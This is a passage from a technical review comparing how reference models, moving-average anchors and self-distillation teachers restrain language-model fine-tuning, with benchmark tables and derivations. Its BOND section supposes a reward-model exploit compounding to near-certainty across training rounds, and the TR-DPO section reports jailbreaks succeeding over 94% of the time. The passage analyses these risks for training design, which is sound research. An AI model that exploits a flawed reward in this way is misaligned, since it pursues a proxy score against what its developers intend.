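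As the gradient fades, the policy also moves away from its reference more slowly. Resetting the reference strengthens the gradient again, which makes it easier for training to correct a bad direction but also to continue further in it. Experiments are needed to determine whether a reset improves quality.

The method, TR-DPO, comes in two forms. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. A soft update changes the reference after every step:

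new reference = α · policy + (1 − α) · old reference.

The two forms can produce references of very different ages. At α = 0.6, the weights in the mix are on average less than one step old, while a reference replaced every 512 steps averages about 256 steps old. Gorbatovski and colleagues still recommend both settings as reasonable starting points.

They tested α from 0.1 to 0.8 and intervals from 16 to 1,024 steps. They used Pythia, a family of open research models, with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters for dialogue and summarization, and Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters as a general assistant. The table gives results for hard updates. For Pythia, GPT-4 compared 500 responses with those of ordinary DPO, and the comparisons not shown in the table were ties. For Llama 3, the table gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that also uses a GPT-4 model as the judge.

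| Reset interval | Pythia 2.8B dialogue: wins / losses against DPO | Llama 3 base: win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 steps | Not reported | 26.4% |
| 32 steps | Not reported | 27.7% |
| 64 steps | 29.6% / 51.0% | 24.3% |
| 128 steps | 39.8% / 40.0% | 21.7% |
| 256 steps | 41.0% / 35.0% | 20.3% |
| 512 steps | 41.8% / 34.2% | Not reported |
| 1,024 steps | 42.8% / 34.6% | Not reported |
| No resets | – | 18.2% |

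Pythia needed long intervals between resets and Llama 3 did best with short ones, so an interval that works for one model and dataset may harm another. Intervals shorter than 16 steps and soft updates with α = 0.9 made training unstable. KTO, a related method that learns from individual responses marked as good or bad, was especially sensitive, and with resets every 64 steps it lost 88% of its dialogue comparisons against ordinary KTO.

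Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since a second table lists 39.8% wins and 36.8% losses for the same 512-step setting shown above with 41.8% and 34.2%. The summarization runs also had little time to benefit from a 512-step interval. At the stated batch size, one pass over the data took about 573 steps, so the only reset came about 60 steps before the end, when the learning rate was already low.

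The gains for Llama 3 were large but depended on the starting model. On AlpacaEval 2, hard updates raised the base version's win rate by 9.5 points and the instruction-tuned version's by only 2.5. On Arena-Hard, which also uses a GPT-4 judge, the instruction-tuned version gained nothing from hard updates and about 2 points from soft ones. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO baselines from other researchers' earlier work and reproduced its set-up.

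The researchers trained Pythia with several values of β to study overoptimization, in which quality falls as a model moves away from its starting point. GPT-4 rated the responses for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness. Ordinary DPO and the versions with updated references scored about the same near the starting model. Farther from it, ordinary DPO deteriorated sooner, while the versions with updated references reached a higher peak and scored better at the same KL divergence from the original model.

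TR-DPO with β = 0.03 ended about as far from the original model as DPO with β = 0.01, which closely fits the theory of resets. The dialogue run lasted about 1,256 steps, so resetting every 512 steps divided it into three rounds, and the β/K rule predicts exactly this threefold ratio. The match may be a coincidence, since soft updates gave a similar result and the rounds probably did not converge. At that distance, TR-DPO gave higher probabilities to both chosen and rejected responses, which suggests that less probability had moved outside the training data. Models equally far from their starting point can therefore differ clearly in quality.

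Updating the reference model had little effect on general abilities. On MixEval, a collection of knowledge and reasoning tests, the Llama 3 base model averaged 71.2 with DPO, 71.1 with soft updates and 71.3 with hard updates. Updating the reference also didn't make the models safer. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, succeeded at least 94% of the time against every version tested. Both findings come from runs of fewer than 500 steps, so they provide little evidence about retention over thousands of steps.

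### Resetting between datasets

A staged variant resets the reference whenever the training data changes. *sDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) trained a 10.7-billion-parameter model on about 12,000 preference examples, then used the resulting model as both the starting policy and the reference for training on about 60,000 more. The final model averaged 74.31 on four multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 72.67 for DPO on all the data at once.

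The order of the data seems to explain the gain. The first dataset was easier, measured by how often the starting model already favored the chosen response. When Kim and colleagues kept the two stages but divided the data at random, the score was 72.56, slightly below ordinary DPO's.

They also found it risky to use a reference model that has already trained on the same examples. On the larger dataset, the log-ratio of chosen to rejected responses averaged −38.6 for the original model, −25.1 after the first stage and 84.4 for a model trained on that dataset. They interpret the last figure as a sign of overfitting. A developer who resets the reference and then repeats the same preference data would start the next round from such a model, and that round would probably push the memorized preferences further.

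### What a reset gives up

After the first reset, the penalty preserves the behaviour the policy had when it was copied, including its faults, rather than the initial model's behaviour.

Suppose a fault has risen from 1% of responses to 30% because the reward favored it, and the developers then correct the reward so that it neither favors nor penalizes the fault. With the initial model as the reference, the fault rate under the optimal policy returns to 1%. With a checkpoint copied just before the correction as the reference, it stays at 30%. If the new reward instead subtracts one point for the fault, and β = 0.5, the optimal rate is 5.5% with the recent checkpoint as the reference and 0.14% with the initial model.

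The long, repetitive responses in ProRL's third run are a fault of this kind. A reset at that point would have made repetition part of the reference model's behavior, and the penalty would then have made it harder to remove. Developers should make repairs like NVIDIA's change to the reward before they reset the reference model.

The choice of new reference model matters most when a drop in scores triggers the reset. NVIDIA describes v2 in one place as resetting the reference to the best checkpoint so far, and in another as resetting it to the current policy. After a drop, the current policy includes the changes that lowered the scores, but the best checkpoint may not. Resetting the reference to the best checkpoint leaves a small penalty that pulls the policy back towards that checkpoint. A developer can also return the policy itself to that checkpoint and resume training.

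### Tracking the distance from the initial model

After a reset, the logged penalty no longer measures drift from the initial model. A simple safeguard is to keep a frozen copy of that model and log the policy's KL divergence from it separately.

Measuring the reverse KL from the initial model takes little compute if it covers only a sample of responses. With DeepSeek's 512 responses per step, checking 256 responses every 50 steps means processing 1% of them with the initial model. The average of ln π(y) − ln π₀(y) over sampled responses y from the current policy π estimates the reverse KL, where π₀ is the initial model. The estimate shows when the policy has adopted behaviour that was rare in the initial model.

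Detecting lost behaviour requires the forward KL. Before training starts, the developers generate responses from the initial model and store them with their log-probabilities. At each check, they run the current policy on the stored responses and average ln π₀(y) − ln π(y) to estimate this KL. The initial model need not run again, and the prompts can cover refusals, general knowledge and other areas outside the training task.

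These logs are most useful just before a reset, when the developers can still decline to replace the reference. If the distance from the initial model has grown since the last reset and held-out scores have not improved, they should read samples of the policy's responses before making it the new reference. They should also save every discarded reference, so that they can trace a fault found later to the round where it appeared.

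## Using a moving average of the model as the reference

A reference reset copies the policy's current weights, including any temporary fluctuation in them. An exponential moving average (EMA) instead moves the reference gradually. Each update keeps a share η, the decay, of the old average and takes the rest from the current weights. If every step's weights contained independent random noise of the same size, a copy would keep all of it, while an average with η = 0.99 would keep about 7%.

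The rule averages the weights rather than the output probabilities, which could in principle produce a useless model. It usually works within one run, because copies that share a starting point tend to lie in a region where the weights between them also perform well. *EMAgnet* (2026), which trains game-playing policies against themselves, cites evidence that averaged models often generalize better and give better-calibrated predictions. It also cites studies in which an averaged anchor made reinforcement learning more stable. Zhang and Ba point out that the average needs no extra memory in a run that already has a KL penalty, because it replaces the stored reference model.

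### How old the anchor is

If the training program updates the average every T steps, the average age of the weights in it settles at T · η/(1 − η) steps. Zhang and Ba recommend η = 0.99 and T = 10, which gives 10 · 0.99/0.01, or 990 steps. The age rises by 10 steps before the next update lowers it again. This anchor is about five times as old as DeepSeek's reference model was on average.

The anchor starts as the initial model, whose share of the average shrinks by a factor of η at each update.

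| Decay and update interval | Average age once settled | Initial model's share after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 9,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, every step | 9 steps | 0.003% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 0.99, every step | 99 steps | 37% | 0.004% | Almost 0 |
| 0.99, every 10 steps | 990 steps | 90% | 37% | 0.01% |
| 0.999, every step | 999 steps | 90% | 37% | 0.01% |

The recommended anchor therefore behaves very differently in short and long runs. After 500 steps, the initial model still makes up 61% of it, so it differs little from a fixed reference. The initial model's share falls to almost zero by 9,000 steps.

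A developer who copies the decay of 0.99 but updates the average at every step gets an anchor only a tenth as old. Some papers also report the share given to the new weights instead of the share kept, so a published rate of 0.01 means η = 0.99. Zhang and Ba measure the interval in iterations, each of which generates new responses and can make several updates on them. With four updates per iteration, their anchor would be nearly 4,000 updates old.

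### When the policy and its average become unstable

If the penalty pulls the policy towards the average too strongly, the policy overshoots. Zhang and Ba use the lag between the policy and the average along one direction in weight space to work out when this happens. With no push from the reward, each step multiplies the lag by η − αβλ, where α is the learning rate, β is the penalty coefficient and λ is how sensitive the responses are to movement in that direction. The table uses η = 0.99 and a starting lag of 1.

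| αβλ | Multiplier per step | Lag after 1, 2 and 3 steps | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.49, 0.24, 0.12 | Shrinks smoothly |
| 1.5 | −0.51 | −0.51, 0.26, −0.13 | Oscillates but shrinks |
| 2.1 | −1.11 | −1.11, 1.23, −1.37 | Grows without limit |

The most sensitive direction, with the value λ_max, becomes unstable first. The whole system is stable if

αβλ_max < 1 + η.

Below η, the lag shrinks smoothly in every direction. Between η and the limit of 1 + η, it still shrinks but oscillates in at least one direction. A fixed anchor corresponds to η = 1, which gives a limit of 2, so an average with η = 0.99 lowers the limit only to 1.99. Always using the previous step's policy as the reference would lower it to 1.

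A developer can check the condition without computing the whole matrix that λ comes from. λ_max cannot exceed the average squared length of the gradient of a response's log-probability, which the developer can estimate from samples. At Zhang and Ba's learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and β of 0.001, plain gradient steps would become unstable only if λ_max reached about 2 billion. But they train with Adam, so this figure does not guarantee stability. The derivation also assumes that the average is updated at every step, though updating it every ten steps barely changes the limit.

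In this analysis, "stable" means only that the policy stays near its average. It can still move steadily away from the initial model.

In the same analysis, Zhang and Ba show that raising η, the per-step decay, increases the level at which the KL divergence from the average settles, unless the developer also raises β or lowers α. In a direction where αβλ is 0.005, raising η from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the settled divergence 6.25 times as large, yet the policy moves away from the initial model at only a quarter of the speed. Someone comparing the logged penalties could easily conclude, wrongly, that the slower-moving average did less to keep the policy near the initial model.

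An averaged anchor also slows changes that strongly affect the responses to training prompts far more than it slows other changes. With a per-step decay of 0.999, the policy moves at 99% of its unpenalized speed in a direction where αβλ is 0.00001, but at only 1% where αβλ is 0.1.

### Results in mathematics and search

Zhang and Ba's method, EMA-PG (EMA policy gradient), combines an averaged anchor with their top-k estimator, which computes the KL divergence exactly for the most likely tokens. For mathematics, they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model that NVIDIA used for ProRL, on 40,000 problems with known answers. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt.

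| Benchmark | Initial model | GRPO | EMA-PG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 82.3 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| AMC 2024 | 49.9 | 65.6 | 68.6 |
| Minerva | 25.6 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 30.6 | 40.0 | 44.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 27.7 | 29.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.6 | 50.8 | 53.9 |
| Average | 43.0 | 50.3 | 52.8 |

The gain is modest but appears on every benchmark. On AIME 2024, for example, the 4.6-point gain amounts to between one and two of the 30 problems. EMA-PG also solved more problems when given 16 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning often makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, while reducing the number it can solve at all. Zhang and Ba take the 16-attempt result as a sign that an averaged anchor counteracts that reduction.

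It is unclear how much of the mathematics gain came from the anchor. Zhang and Ba credit the averaged anchor when discussing the results, but elsewhere they credit its combination with the top-k estimator.

In their search experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on questions from two datasets and tested it on questions from seven. Three of the test sets contain general questions, and the other four contain questions that require combining several facts. The averages for the two groups show that the anchor and the estimator helped with different kinds of questions.

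| Training method | General questions | Multi-step questions | All seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 8.6% | 3.9% | 5.9% |
| GRPO, fixed anchor | 47.2% | 19.1% | 31.2% |
| GRPO, averaged anchor | 51.2% | 22.5% | 34.8% |
| Averaged anchor, top-k forward KL | 52.8% | 34.5% | 42.3% |
| Averaged anchor, top-k reverse KL with extra term | 52.9% | 34.7% | 42.5% |

Replacing the fixed anchor with a moving average added 4.0 points on general questions and 3.4 on multi-step ones. Then replacing the K3 estimator with top-k forward KL added 1.6 points on general questions and 12.0 on multi-step ones. Changing the anchor accounts for about a third of the total 11.1-point improvement. The forward-KL run also used half the learning rate of the others, which might have contributed to its gain. But the reverse-KL run with the extra term, which spreads probability away from the most likely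 tokens, did just as well at the normal rate.

Zhang and Ba also tried several decay values with the top-k estimator. A decay of 0.99, with an update every ten steps, worked best for both directions of KL and beat a fixed anchor, so the benefit of averaging did not depend on using the weaker K3 estimator. The best decay probably depends on the length of the run and the learning rate, because together these determine how far the policy moves during the anchor's 990-step lag. A decay of 0.99 may therefore not be the best value for a run ten times as long.

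Five of the seven search test sets were absent from training, and the averaged anchor raised the average score on those five from 29.3% to 32.5%, so the improvement carried over to new questions of the same kind. Zhang and Ba did not test whether the mathematics model could still write code or hold a conversation, or whether the search model could still do tasks without a search engine. They also did not report how far the policies ended up from their initial models. Their results support using an averaged anchor to learn the trained task, but they don't show whether it helps the model retain other abilities.

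### WARP: returning part of the way to the initial model

An earlier method pairs the averaged anchor with a step that moves the finished model back towards its starting point. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 7B as a conversational assistant, with a reward model trained on human preferences. Their initial model was a supervised fine-tuned version of Gemma. WARP stands for Weight Averaged Rewarded Policies, and one iteration has three stages:

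1. Train two or more policies separately, each with its own moving average as the reference model.
2. Merge them into one model.
3. Move the merged model most of the way back towards the model that the iteration started from.

The result can then serve as the starting point for another iteration.

In the first stage, the standard settings were 9,000 training steps, β = 0.1 and a decay of 0.99 at every step, which makes the anchor about 99 steps old. The description of the experiment comparing anchors gives a decay of 0.9, which makes it 9 steps old. With either value, the initial model's influence on the anchor is gone long before training ends. Ramé and colleagues see this as an advantage because the penalty holds the policy near the initial model at first and gradually releases it.

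They compared the averaged anchor with fixed anchors at several penalty coefficients, and plotted the reward against the KL divergence from the initial model. With a fixed anchor, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 on the reward model's scale for β = 0.1 and reached about −0.46 for β = 0.01. Without a penalty, the reward rose quickly, but the divergence reached 200 nats within about 1,000 steps, when they stopped the run. The averaged anchor with β = 0.1 reached higher rewards than either fixed-anchor run.

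At low divergence from the initial model, however, the fixed anchor with β = 0.01 did as well as the averaged one. The averaged anchor did better only at higher divergence, and Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model approximates human preferences well only near the initial model. They had already used the largest reward model available, so they had no stronger one to check whether the extra reward reflected a real improvement.

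In direct comparisons of responses, a policy trained with only an averaged anchor did about as well as Google's previous release of Gemma 7B. Ramé and colleagues compared each model with the open model Mixtral, scoring each comparison from −1.5 for "much worse" to 1.5 for "much better". The policy with only an averaged anchor had a mean score of 0.07, and the previous Gemma release had 0.08. The mean rose to 0.13 after one full iteration of WARP and 0.18 after three. Most of the improvement over the earlier release therefore came from merging, interpolation and repetition. The comparisons did not include a policy trained with a fixed anchor, so they don't show how much the choice of anchor mattered.

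### Merging and interpolation

The merging stage works with each policy's change from its starting point, the difference between its final and initial weights. Ramé and colleagues trained the policies on the same prompts in different orders and found that their changes were almost at right angles. A plain average of two such changes of equal length is only 71% as long as either, so it pulls the model back towards the start. WARP uses spherical interpolation, which preserves the length:

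merged weights = initial weights + [sin((1 − s)Ω)/sin Ω] · δ₁ + [sin(sΩ)/sin Ω] · δ₂.

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the two changes, Ω is the angle between them, and s is the weight on the second policy. At 90 degrees and s = 0.5, both changes are multiplied by 0.71, compared with 0.5 in a plain average. Spherical merging gave higher rewards than either policy at a slightly higher divergence, while plain averaging mainly lowered the divergence.

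The last stage moves the merged model back toward the initial model, which reverses some of the drift that the averaged anchor allowed. It keeps only a chosen share of the merged model's change, usually 30%. Because divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, keeping 30% of a small change leaves about 9% of the divergence. Ramé and colleagues prove only that at most 30% of the divergence remains, assuming that the model's outputs change linearly with its weights. They found that reward fell proportionally less than divergence, so this stage gave more reward at a given divergence than stopping the original training runs early.

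A developer can choose the interpolation share after training by testing several values on held-out tasks. This makes it easier to tune than β, which requires a new run for each value. A longer run followed by a larger move back also gave better results than a shorter run, even at low divergence.

Repeating the procedure for three iterations takes 46,000 training steps, because each of the two policies trains for 9,000, then 7,000, then 7,000 steps. Training a single policy takes 9,000. The preference scores stopped improving after the third iteration, although the curve of reward against divergence still improved slightly.

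After three iterations, the WARP model beat the previous Gemma release on all six benchmarks of knowledge, coding and reasoning. It scored 66.8% on the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K, compared with 55.6% for the earlier release, and 57.6% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 56.4%. These gains are encouraging because the training prompts were conversations. But WARP did not start from the earlier release, which was a different fine-tuned model, so the differences do not measure retention. Measuring retention would require the starting model's scores on the same tests, and ideally the scores of policies trained with fixed and averaged anchors.

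### Why WARP did badly on the search tasks

In Zhang and Ba's search experiment, WARP averaged 10.6%, less than five points above the untrained model. The averaged anchor cannot fully explain this small gain, since adding one to GRPO improved GRPO's score.

Zhang and Ba blame WARP's failure on its sequence-level penalty. That is plausible for long responses, but other evidence suggests that this kind of penalty alone doesn't explain so large a failure. PPO, which usually puts its penalty in the reward too, scored 30.3% on the same tests. Shah and colleagues also got good results in mathematics with a penalty in the reward, though their responses were short.

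The strength of the penalty is another possible cause. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a response of 500 tokens diverges from the anchor by 5 nats. With a sequence-level penalty and the β of 0.1 that Ramé and colleagues used, this divergence subtracts 0.5 from the reward. Zhang and Ba's method averages over tokens and uses β = 0.001, so the same divergence subtracts 0.00001. If the WARP baseline kept its published coefficient, the penalty would have severely slowed the policy's learning. The policy could then have scored badly in a run of limited length even if it would eventually have learned the task.

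The interpolation stage could also hurt performance. A conversational model may keep much of its improvement when interpolation retains 30% of its weight change, but a model that has just learned to call a search engine might lose that ability altogether. If the baseline left this stage out, the experiment tested only part of WARP.

The comparison suggests that WARP's settings for conversation should not be reused unchanged for search. It is weak evidence about sequence-level penalties and does not count against averaged anchors. A better test would vary the form of the penalty, tune β separately for each form, and keep GRPO, the averaged anchor and the learning rate fixed.

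### A moving anchor for imitating the best response

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses a moving anchor to reduce the compute needed for a different kind of training. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. It works well but takes N times as much compute per answer, so BOND trains the policy to produce responses of that quality in one attempt.

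A moving anchor saves computation because the gains from each round compound. Suppose the policy learns to match the best of two responses from its anchor and then becomes the new anchor. The best of two responses from this anchor is equivalent to the best of four from the initial model. After ten rounds, the policy matches the best of 1,024 responses from the initial model, although each round compares only two at a time.

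Reward errors compound in the same way. If the reward model scores an exploit above other responses, and the exploit appears in 1% of the initial model's responses, its probability rises to about 27% after five ideal rounds and more than 99.9% after ten. Sessa and colleagues report that BOND improved Gemma models more than other RLHF methods did on several benchmarks, but this result is for the whole method and does not show how much the moving anchor contributed.

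### Elastic Reset: moving the policy back to its average

Elastic Reset, which Noukhovitch and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a moving average to replace the policy itself. As Zhang and Ba note, the average does not serve as the reference model. At intervals, the training program does two things in order:

1. It replaces the policy's weights with their moving average.
2. It sets the average back to the initial model.

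The policy therefore loses some of its most recent changes at each reset, and the new average starts again from the initial model. A reference reset instead leaves the policy unchanged and updates the reference.

Restarting the average from the initial model at each reset can limit drift even without a penalty. Suppose the reward moves the policy one unit in the same direction at every step, the decay is 0.995, and a reset occurs every 400 steps. After 400 steps the policy is 400 units from the initial model and its average is 228 units away, so the reset moves the policy back to 228. After the second and third resets, the policy is at 425 and 595. These positions approach about 1,690 units, because the initial model makes up 13% of the average at each reset.

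After 10,000 steps the policy would be about 1,650 units from the initial model. In the earlier linear example, a penalty against a fixed anchor held the policy at 200 units, while the same penalty against a moving average let it travel 5,050. Elastic Reset falls between the two here, but a longer interval or a faster average would raise its limit. With a decay of 0.99, the initial model's share at each reset would be only 2%, and the limit would be about 17,000 units.

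Noukhovitch and colleagues found that the policy recovered quickly after each reset and reached higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps. The method gave the best results to date on a small translation benchmark and beat every baseline on a task that rewarded positive film reviews. It also produced a better technical question-answering assistant from Meta's LLaMA-7B language model.

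These tasks suit a method that discards recent changes, because their rewards are imperfect and the initial model already writes fluently. In a long mathematics run with reliable rewards, each reset could erase newly learned skills, and the policy would have to spend part of every cycle relearning them. A developer considering Elastic Reset for such a run should save the policy just before each reset and compare it with the averaged model, both on the training task and on abilities that the reward does not cover.

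## Choosing a teacher when a language model learns from itself

In most of the methods covered so far, a reward changes the policy and an anchor limits the change. In on-policy self-distillation, one copy of the model, called the teacher, does both. Researchers have compared frozen, averaged and current teachers within the same training method, which directly tests how old an anchor should be.

### How the method works

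A language model often does better when its prompt contains help. Shenfeld and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on requests that required the right call to a software tool. It got 42% right alone and 100% when the prompt also held an expert's demonstration for that request. On-policy self-distillation trains the model to do as well without the help. Each step has four parts:

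1. The policy answers a question without help.
2. The training program writes a second prompt that adds extra information, such as a correct solution, a demonstration or an error message.
3. The program runs the teacher on this longer prompt, followed by the policy's answer. The teacher generates no text, but at each position it gives a probability for every possible next token.
4. An update moves the policy's probabilities towards the teacher's.

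*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Qwen3-8B. Asked for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, the model wrote a range ending at n + 1. The teacher's extra information was "Don't include n." If the policy gave the token "+" a probability of 0.9 and the teacher, with this information in its prompt, gave it 0.1, the difference in log-probability would be ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, and the update would make that token less likely. Where the two agree on a token, the difference is zero, so the update doesn't push its probability either way. GRPO would instead give every token in the response the same score.

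Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 131 competitive programming problems from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%.

### The teacher as an anchor

To see how the teacher restrains the policy, write π_T for the model with the teacher's weights, x for the question and c for the extra information. With the reverse KL as the loss, the push on a response y is

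ln π_T(y|x, c) − ln π(y|x) = [ln π_T(y|x, c) − ln π_T(y|x)] − [ln π(y|x) − ln π_T(y|x)].

The first bracket is how much the extra information raises the response's log-probability, and it acts as a reward. The second bracket, averaged over the policy's responses, is the policy's KL divergence from the teacher's weights without the extra information. Self-distillation is therefore like ordinary training with a KL penalty coefficient of 1 and the teacher's weights as the reference model.

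A frozen teacher gives training a fixed end point, where the policy answers without a demonstration as the initial model did with one. Shenfeld and colleagues found that, on the tool-use task, the initial model with a demonstration was 0.68 nats from the initial model without one. A policy that matched a frozen teacher exactly would drift from the initial model by about that much on those prompts.

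When the teacher uses the current weights, the second bracket is zero and nothing holds the policy near the initial model. Suppose help raises the initial model's accuracy from 10% to 60%, which multiplies the odds by 13.5. A frozen teacher would bring the policy to 60%. If that policy then became the teacher and help again multiplied its odds by 13.5, the next round would bring accuracy to 95%. Gains compound in the same way with reference resets, and more gradually with an averaged teacher.

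Side effects of the help also compound. Shenfeld and colleagues noticed that trained policies sometimes began responses with phrases like "Based on the text" when the prompt contained no text. The policies had learned the phrasing from the teacher, whose prompt did contain a text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss largely stopped this.

The target can still change when the teacher's weights are frozen. In SDPO, the correct solutions in the teacher's prompt come from the current policy, and the error messages describe its latest attempts, so both change as the policy improves. This may be why SDPO with a frozen teacher reached 48.8%, even though the untrained model solved only 42.5% of the problems when its prompt included an error message and a correct solution.

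### Four teachers for programming

Hübotter and colleagues compared four teachers on the programming problems, running each three times. The table shows the best and average accuracy within 90 steps, with standard errors.

| Teacher | Best accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Current weights | 36.1 ± 1.6% | 29.8 ± 1.3% |
| Frozen initial model | 48.8 ± 0.7% | 44.4 ± 0.2% |
| Moving average, rate 0.01 | 49.3 ± 0.3% | 45.3 ± 0.2% |
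| Blend of initial and current, α = 0.01 | 50.6 ± 0.9% | 45.6 ± 0.2% |

The current teacher did much worse than the others. Its best score was 12.7 points below the frozen teacher's, with a standard error of about 1.7 points on the difference. Even that score overstates how well it worked, because training with the current teacher eventually diverged.

The best scores of the other three teachers are too close to rank. The blend led the frozen teacher by 1.8 points (standard error 1.1), and the moving average led it by 0.5 (standard error 0.8). Their average scores are easier to tell apart. On average score, the blend led the frozen teacher by 1.2 points and the moving average led it by 0.9, both with a standard error of about 0.3. These differences are small but probably real, though three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise.

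The blend combines two sets of probabilities for each token, both computed with the extra information in the prompt:

blended teacher ∝ (initial teacher)^(1 − α) · (current teacher)^α.

Hübotter and colleagues derive this formula from a constraint. The blended teacher favors tokens to which the current teacher assigns higher probability than the initial teacher does, as strongly as a limit on its KL divergence from the initial teacher allows. A larger α corresponds to a looser limit. They call this a trust-region teacher, although it limits the distance from the initial model, not from a recent snapshot.

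At α = 0.01, the blend is almost the same as the frozen initial teacher. If the initial teacher gives a token 10% probability and the current teacher gives it 50%, the blend gives it 10.2%. Even if the current teacher gave it 99.99%, the blend would give it only 11%.

The end points are also nearly the same. As with penalties against both the initial model and the latest policy, how far the recent copy moves the end point depends on its weight, α. The policy settles as if it had applied the extra information 1/(1 − α) times, or 1.01 times for α = 0.01, while a frozen teacher leads it to apply the information exactly once. The blend's high score is thus weak evidence for letting the teacher follow the policy, and some of its lead may come from chance differences between runs.

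It is less certain how far the averaged teacher had moved. If the program updated the average once per step, the initial model still made up 40% of it at step 90. But the published settings divide each step's 32 questions into minibatches of one. If the program updated the average after each minibatch, the initial model's share fell below 1% by step 15.

The moving average needs memory for another set of weights. The blend needs an extra pass through the initial model, but no extra memory if the run already stores that model for a KL penalty.

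After the programming runs, Hübotter and colleagues tested abilities that the training had not covered.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| Difficult user requests (ArenaHard) | 14.0 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 13.7 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 62.3 | 62.9 |
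| Average | 43.5 | 41.8 | 42.4 |

SDPO kept slightly more of the initial model's performance than GRPO, which ran without a KL penalty. Both lost about a fifth of the creative-writing score, though the average dropped only slightly. These results compare two training methods, so they don't show which teacher preserves the most performance.

### Learning from demonstrations

Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), a method from Shenfeld and colleagues, puts an expert's demonstration in the teacher's prompt and needs no reward. In their comparison, a moving average of the policy's weights made the best teacher. A frozen teacher gave stable training but lower accuracy, which they attribute to the teacher not reflecting what the policy had learned. Using the policy's current weights as the teacher made training highly unstable. They explain that small random changes in the policy's token probabilities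 also changed the teacher, which then reinforced those changes.

They also trained one model on tool use, then science questions, then medical questions. The model learned each task and kept its accuracy on the earlier ones. With supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, accuracy on a task dropped once training moved to the next.

When a model learns tasks in sequence, an averaged teacher may have an advantage over one frozen at the very start, because by the second task it has absorbed what the policy learned in the first. On prompts that resemble the first task, the frozen teacher could pull the policy back towards its untrained behaviour. A developer could instead freeze a new teacher at the start of each task, which is a form of reference reset. The three-task experiment used only an averaged teacher, so it doesn't show whether either kind of frozen teacher would have done worse.

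In separate runs on single tasks, SDFT preserved most of the model's earlier abilities. The average over six general tests was 65.5 before training, 65.4 after training on tool use or medicine, and 64.5 after training on science. But the science run lowered the score for following format instructions from 74.3 to 66.8.

### Why a moving teacher did worse in mathematics

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, applied SDPO to about 14,000 mathematics problems and got the opposite result. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before answering, a frozen teacher did better than a moving-average teacher with an update rate of 0.05.

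Even the frozen teacher, with full solutions in its prompt, cut the policy's accuracy by about 40% on AIME 2024 and by about 15% on AMC 2023, an easier competition. The averaged teacher made responses even shorter and reduced accuracy further. GRPO raised the AIME score from 54.7% to 56.0%.

Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to a loss of expressed uncertainty. Reasoning models often express uncertainty about a step with words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check". To test how a solution in the prompt affects the use of these words, the researchers took 100 problems that the model solved only sometimes and gave it different versions of a solution to each.

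| Added to the prompt | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Uncertainty words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A model given the full solution has little reason to express doubt about its steps, but the policy must later solve new problems without a solution to consult. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses written with the full solution in view, its AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. It fell only to 51.0% after fine-tuning on 800 correct responses written without the solution. They also penalized uncertainty words during GRPO training. This lowered accuracy, though by less than SDPO did, so losing these words seems to cause part of the drop in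 accuracy.

A moving teacher adds a feedback loop:

1. The solution in its prompt makes the teacher less likely to express doubt.
2. The policy learns to express less doubt without the solution.
3. The moving average takes in the policy's new weights, so the teacher would now express less doubt even without a solution.
4. The solution lowers the teacher's expressed doubt further, and the cycle repeats.

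The table gives a rough idea of how quickly this could compound. Uncertainty words make up about 1.4% of the tokens in responses written without help and 0.47% in those written with the full solution. A policy that matched a frozen teacher would stop at 0.47%. If each new teacher matched the latest policy and the solution cut the share threefold each time, it would fall to 0.16% after a second round and 0.05% after a third.

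Training with a frozen teacher can partly correct itself. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in its long-reasoning mode, responses shortened sharply and then lengthened a little. They suggest that the teacher then expressed more doubt because the shorter solutions in its prompt contained less information.

Freezing the teacher does not remove the original problem. Lowering the learning rate tenfold only delayed the decline. Asking the teacher to express uncertainty raised accuracy slightly, but the policy still ended well below its starting accuracy. Removing the reasoning from the solution in the teacher's prompt helped more, but accuracy on new problems remained lower than before training.

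Self-distillation can still improve a model's mathematics when the teacher is frozen. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) froze the teacher because this stabilized training and discouraged drift. After 100 training steps, average accuracy on three competitions rose from 37.1% to 42.5% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 61.8% to 63.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model, but only from 61.2% to 61.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model.

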